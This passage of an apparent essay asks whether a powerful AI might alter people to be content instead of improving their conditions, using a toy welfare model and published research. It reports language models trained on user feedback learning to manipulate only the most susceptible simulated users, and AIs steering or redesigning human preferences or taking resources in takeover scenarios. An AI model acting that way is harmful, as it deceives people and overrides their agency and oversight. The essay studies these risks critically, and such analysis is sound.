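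If alteration were impossible, the AI would improve conditions whenever *v* was above about 2.7 (40 ÷ 15). When *v* is between 2.7 and 7.6, people therefore miss out on better conditions because the AI alters them instead, which takes fewer resources. When *v* is between 0.2 and 2.7, the AI would otherwise have done nothing, so by its own measure alteration leaves people better off. Defenders of disenhancement mostly assume that farmers are in the lower range, while critics suspect that some could be pushed into the higher one.

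Altering someone also makes the AI less likely to improve their conditions later. After the alteration, better conditions would add only 5 points and still cost 40, so the AI would provide them only if *v* were above 8. At a *v* of 5, the AI would improve conditions for someone it couldn't alter, but not for someone it had already altered.

So far, people are better off under a more caring AI, because at a high enough *v* it improves their conditions. That stops being true if alteration can do more than relieve distress. Suppose alteration can add 60 points by making people blissful wherever they live, and that better conditions then add nothing. Alteration is now worth 60*v* − 2, which beats doing nothing once *v* is above about 0.03 and always beats better conditions. Above that threshold, caring more about people would not change the AI's choice. If better conditions still added their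 15 points to an altered person's score, an AI with *v* above 2.7 would alter people and also improve their conditions.

A rule against altering anyone who refuses changes these results. If someone refuses, the AI can only improve her conditions or do nothing, so it improves them whenever *v* is above 2.7, however many points alteration would have added. Below 2.7, it does nothing for her. Her refusal is a mistake by the AI's measure, but she may reasonably prefer an unimproved life to an altered one.

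People who share the same conditions can also protect each other by refusing. Suppose ten people live together, better conditions for the whole group cost 400, and the AI may alter only those who agree. With alteration worth 10 points again, the results are:

| People who refuse | *v* above which the AI improves conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |

Each refusal makes better conditions more likely for everyone, as with the workers in the hot warehouse. But if alteration adds 60 points and nine people accept it, only the tenth person would gain from better conditions. The AI would then spend the 400 needed to raise her score by 15 only if *v* were above about 27. The rule would still protect her from alteration, but she would probably have to keep living in conditions that no longer bothered anyone else.

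### Changing what people want

The rule also assumes that the AI can't influence whether people refuse. An AI that could make people content with their conditions could probably also make them content to be altered.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a simple version of this problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A program that chooses what people see on social media might be rewarded for each click. It can get more clicks by learning what each person likes, and more still by gradually changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. The program needs no theory of human psychology and nobody has to intend the result, because training favours whatever gets more clicks.

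Carroll, Russell and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods for training AI to serve people's preferences treat those preferences as fixed. In their model, the AI's actions can change what a person wants as well as what she gets. They compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for. Each one either risked encouraging the AI to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or made it too cautious.

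Suppose a man rates his cramped flat at 3 out of 10 and would rate a larger one at 8. If the AI's score depends on the preferences he has at the time, it can get a 9 by making him love cramped flats. If the score depends on his original preferences, making him love the flat still earns only a 3, so the AI has a reason to find him a larger one. But it would also have to ignore any later change of mind, even one he reached by himself for good reasons.

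A more cautious AI might limit itself to influencing people in ways that both their earlier and later selves would approve of. This would rule out making the man love his flat, if his earlier self objected. It might also rule out a good teacher's influence on a fourteen-year-old who didn't want to become someone who enjoys reading.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the same two mistakes on a much larger scale. They imagine one AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and another that lets people change but steers them towards its own odd preferences. Soares asked elsewhere whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. A baby doesn't want to become an adult, but hardly anyone would be grateful to have been kept a baby.

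In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

The models in this experiment sought approval and had no concern for anyone's welfare, and the users weren't real people. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on consent alone. If an AI asked a million people whether they wanted to be altered, it might deal fairly with most of them while manipulating the few who were easiest to persuade.

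### Would an AI have a farmer's reasons?

A farmer usually has a financial reason not to improve bad conditions, since more space per hen means fewer hens or a bigger barn. A powerful AI might have no such reason, because it wouldn't need human labour or sell anything that people produce. If it cared about people at all, it might give them good conditions rather than alter them.

The AI might still want the land, energy and sunlight that people live on, since these are useful for almost any purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides it can't spare much matter for humans, so it turns them into simulated minds and leaves them in a computer. Christiano thinks an AI would gain very little by not keeping Earth habitable. He guesses that keeping it livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

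Whether such a small saving would tempt an AI depends on how it values resources. If it values the last galaxy it acquires as much as the first, a cost of 40 will matter as much to it when it owns a billion planets as when it owns one. But it might set aside a small, fixed share of its resources for people. If its resources were vast, a trillionth of them would probably cover everything in the model, so the AI would choose whatever gave the highest welfare score, regardless of cost. It would improve people's conditions if alteration adds 10 points, and alter people if it adds 60.

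The farm comparison may be misleading about why an AI would alter humans. People propose disenhancing livestock mainly because better farming costs too much. A rich AI with a fixed budget for people wouldn't have that reason, but it might still alter them if its welfare criterion counted only how they felt. The Superhappies have this second motive, which is more worrying because making the AI richer or kinder wouldn't remove it.

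The strongest reason for optimism is that an AI trained on human writing would learn how much people dislike altering humans or animals instead of their conditions. That writing includes condemnation of lobotomy, the public's distaste for blind chickens, and many examples of people respecting each other's choices. Christiano argues more generally that developers select AI systems for doing things that humans like or for seeming kind, and that this could produce some real kindness, as other pressures did in human evolution.

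But an AI can know that people object without caring that they do. Human writing also includes philosophers' arguments for disenhancement and a long record of how people treat animals that can't stop them. An AI that tried to make its values more consistent might decide that people's revulsion was a bias, as Sandøe and colleagues suspect it partly is.

One commenter in the exchange with Soares was more hopeful, arguing that an AI that already had some kindness would steer its development towards something recognisably kind, because it wouldn't knowingly turn itself into something that horrified it. Habryka answered that an AI's reflection could seem fine to the AI and still horrify him. He gave the example of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it seem to endorse views such as hedonistic utilitarianism, which they reached by a process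 that horrifies him but not them. The commenter's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that the AI would approve of what it became, but a weaker reason to expect that we would, because the AI could be recognisably kind in the way the Superhappies are.

Unlike livestock, people can say what they want, so an AI that cared even slightly about their wishes would soon find out that most of them don't want to be redesigned. If it were unsure what they wanted, it could also leave them alone, as one participant in the exchange with Soares said he would do with aliens whose preferences he feared getting wrong. That would be safer than altering them, though it would do nothing for people who were suffering and wanted help.

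### What developers are aiming for

AI developers say they don't want their models to act as benefactors of this kind. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. A model that helps people with their own projects, and has no welfare score of its own to maximise, has no reason to alter those people.

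In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. Two of them, faithfulness to human intent and human agency, bear directly on this problem. The company calls the first the foundation of its approach. The second means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Making people content with bad conditions would usually do the opposite, because they would have less reason to act.

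These values can conflict, even in ordinary conversations. Suppose a lonely man asks a chatbot to help him stop minding that he has no friends. Doing so would respect his request, but helping him meet people might improve his life more. A good friend would probably ask him some questions first and might help with both. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples may help least in cases like this one, where changing the person and changing his situation are both reasonable.

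Training also has to instil a written aim in the model, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some alignment training of older Claude models carried over to very different situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on that test but not on separate audits.

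This suggests that a model could learn to respect refusals more reliably from the reasons to respect them than from a long list of refusals. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise much better than others. We can learn little from either about a model that could redesign people, because no model has had that option. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what an AI would do with far more power, and the gap between training and use would be very large in this case.

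Even an AI that never altered anyone might leave people unfree. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that benevolence isn't enough. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices without regard to her interests, even if they never use it. On this view, people who lived comfortably under a superintelligent AI would lack freedom because it could redesign them at will.

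A hedonist would see no loss here unless the AI's power made people anxious. But most people would want more than the AI's good intentions, since they couldn't do anything if those intentions changed. Sparrow's objection is weaker against an AI that humans can correct or switch off, because its power over them depends partly on their permission. OpenAI wants its models to remain under human oversight, which would answer much of the objection as long as the oversight worked.
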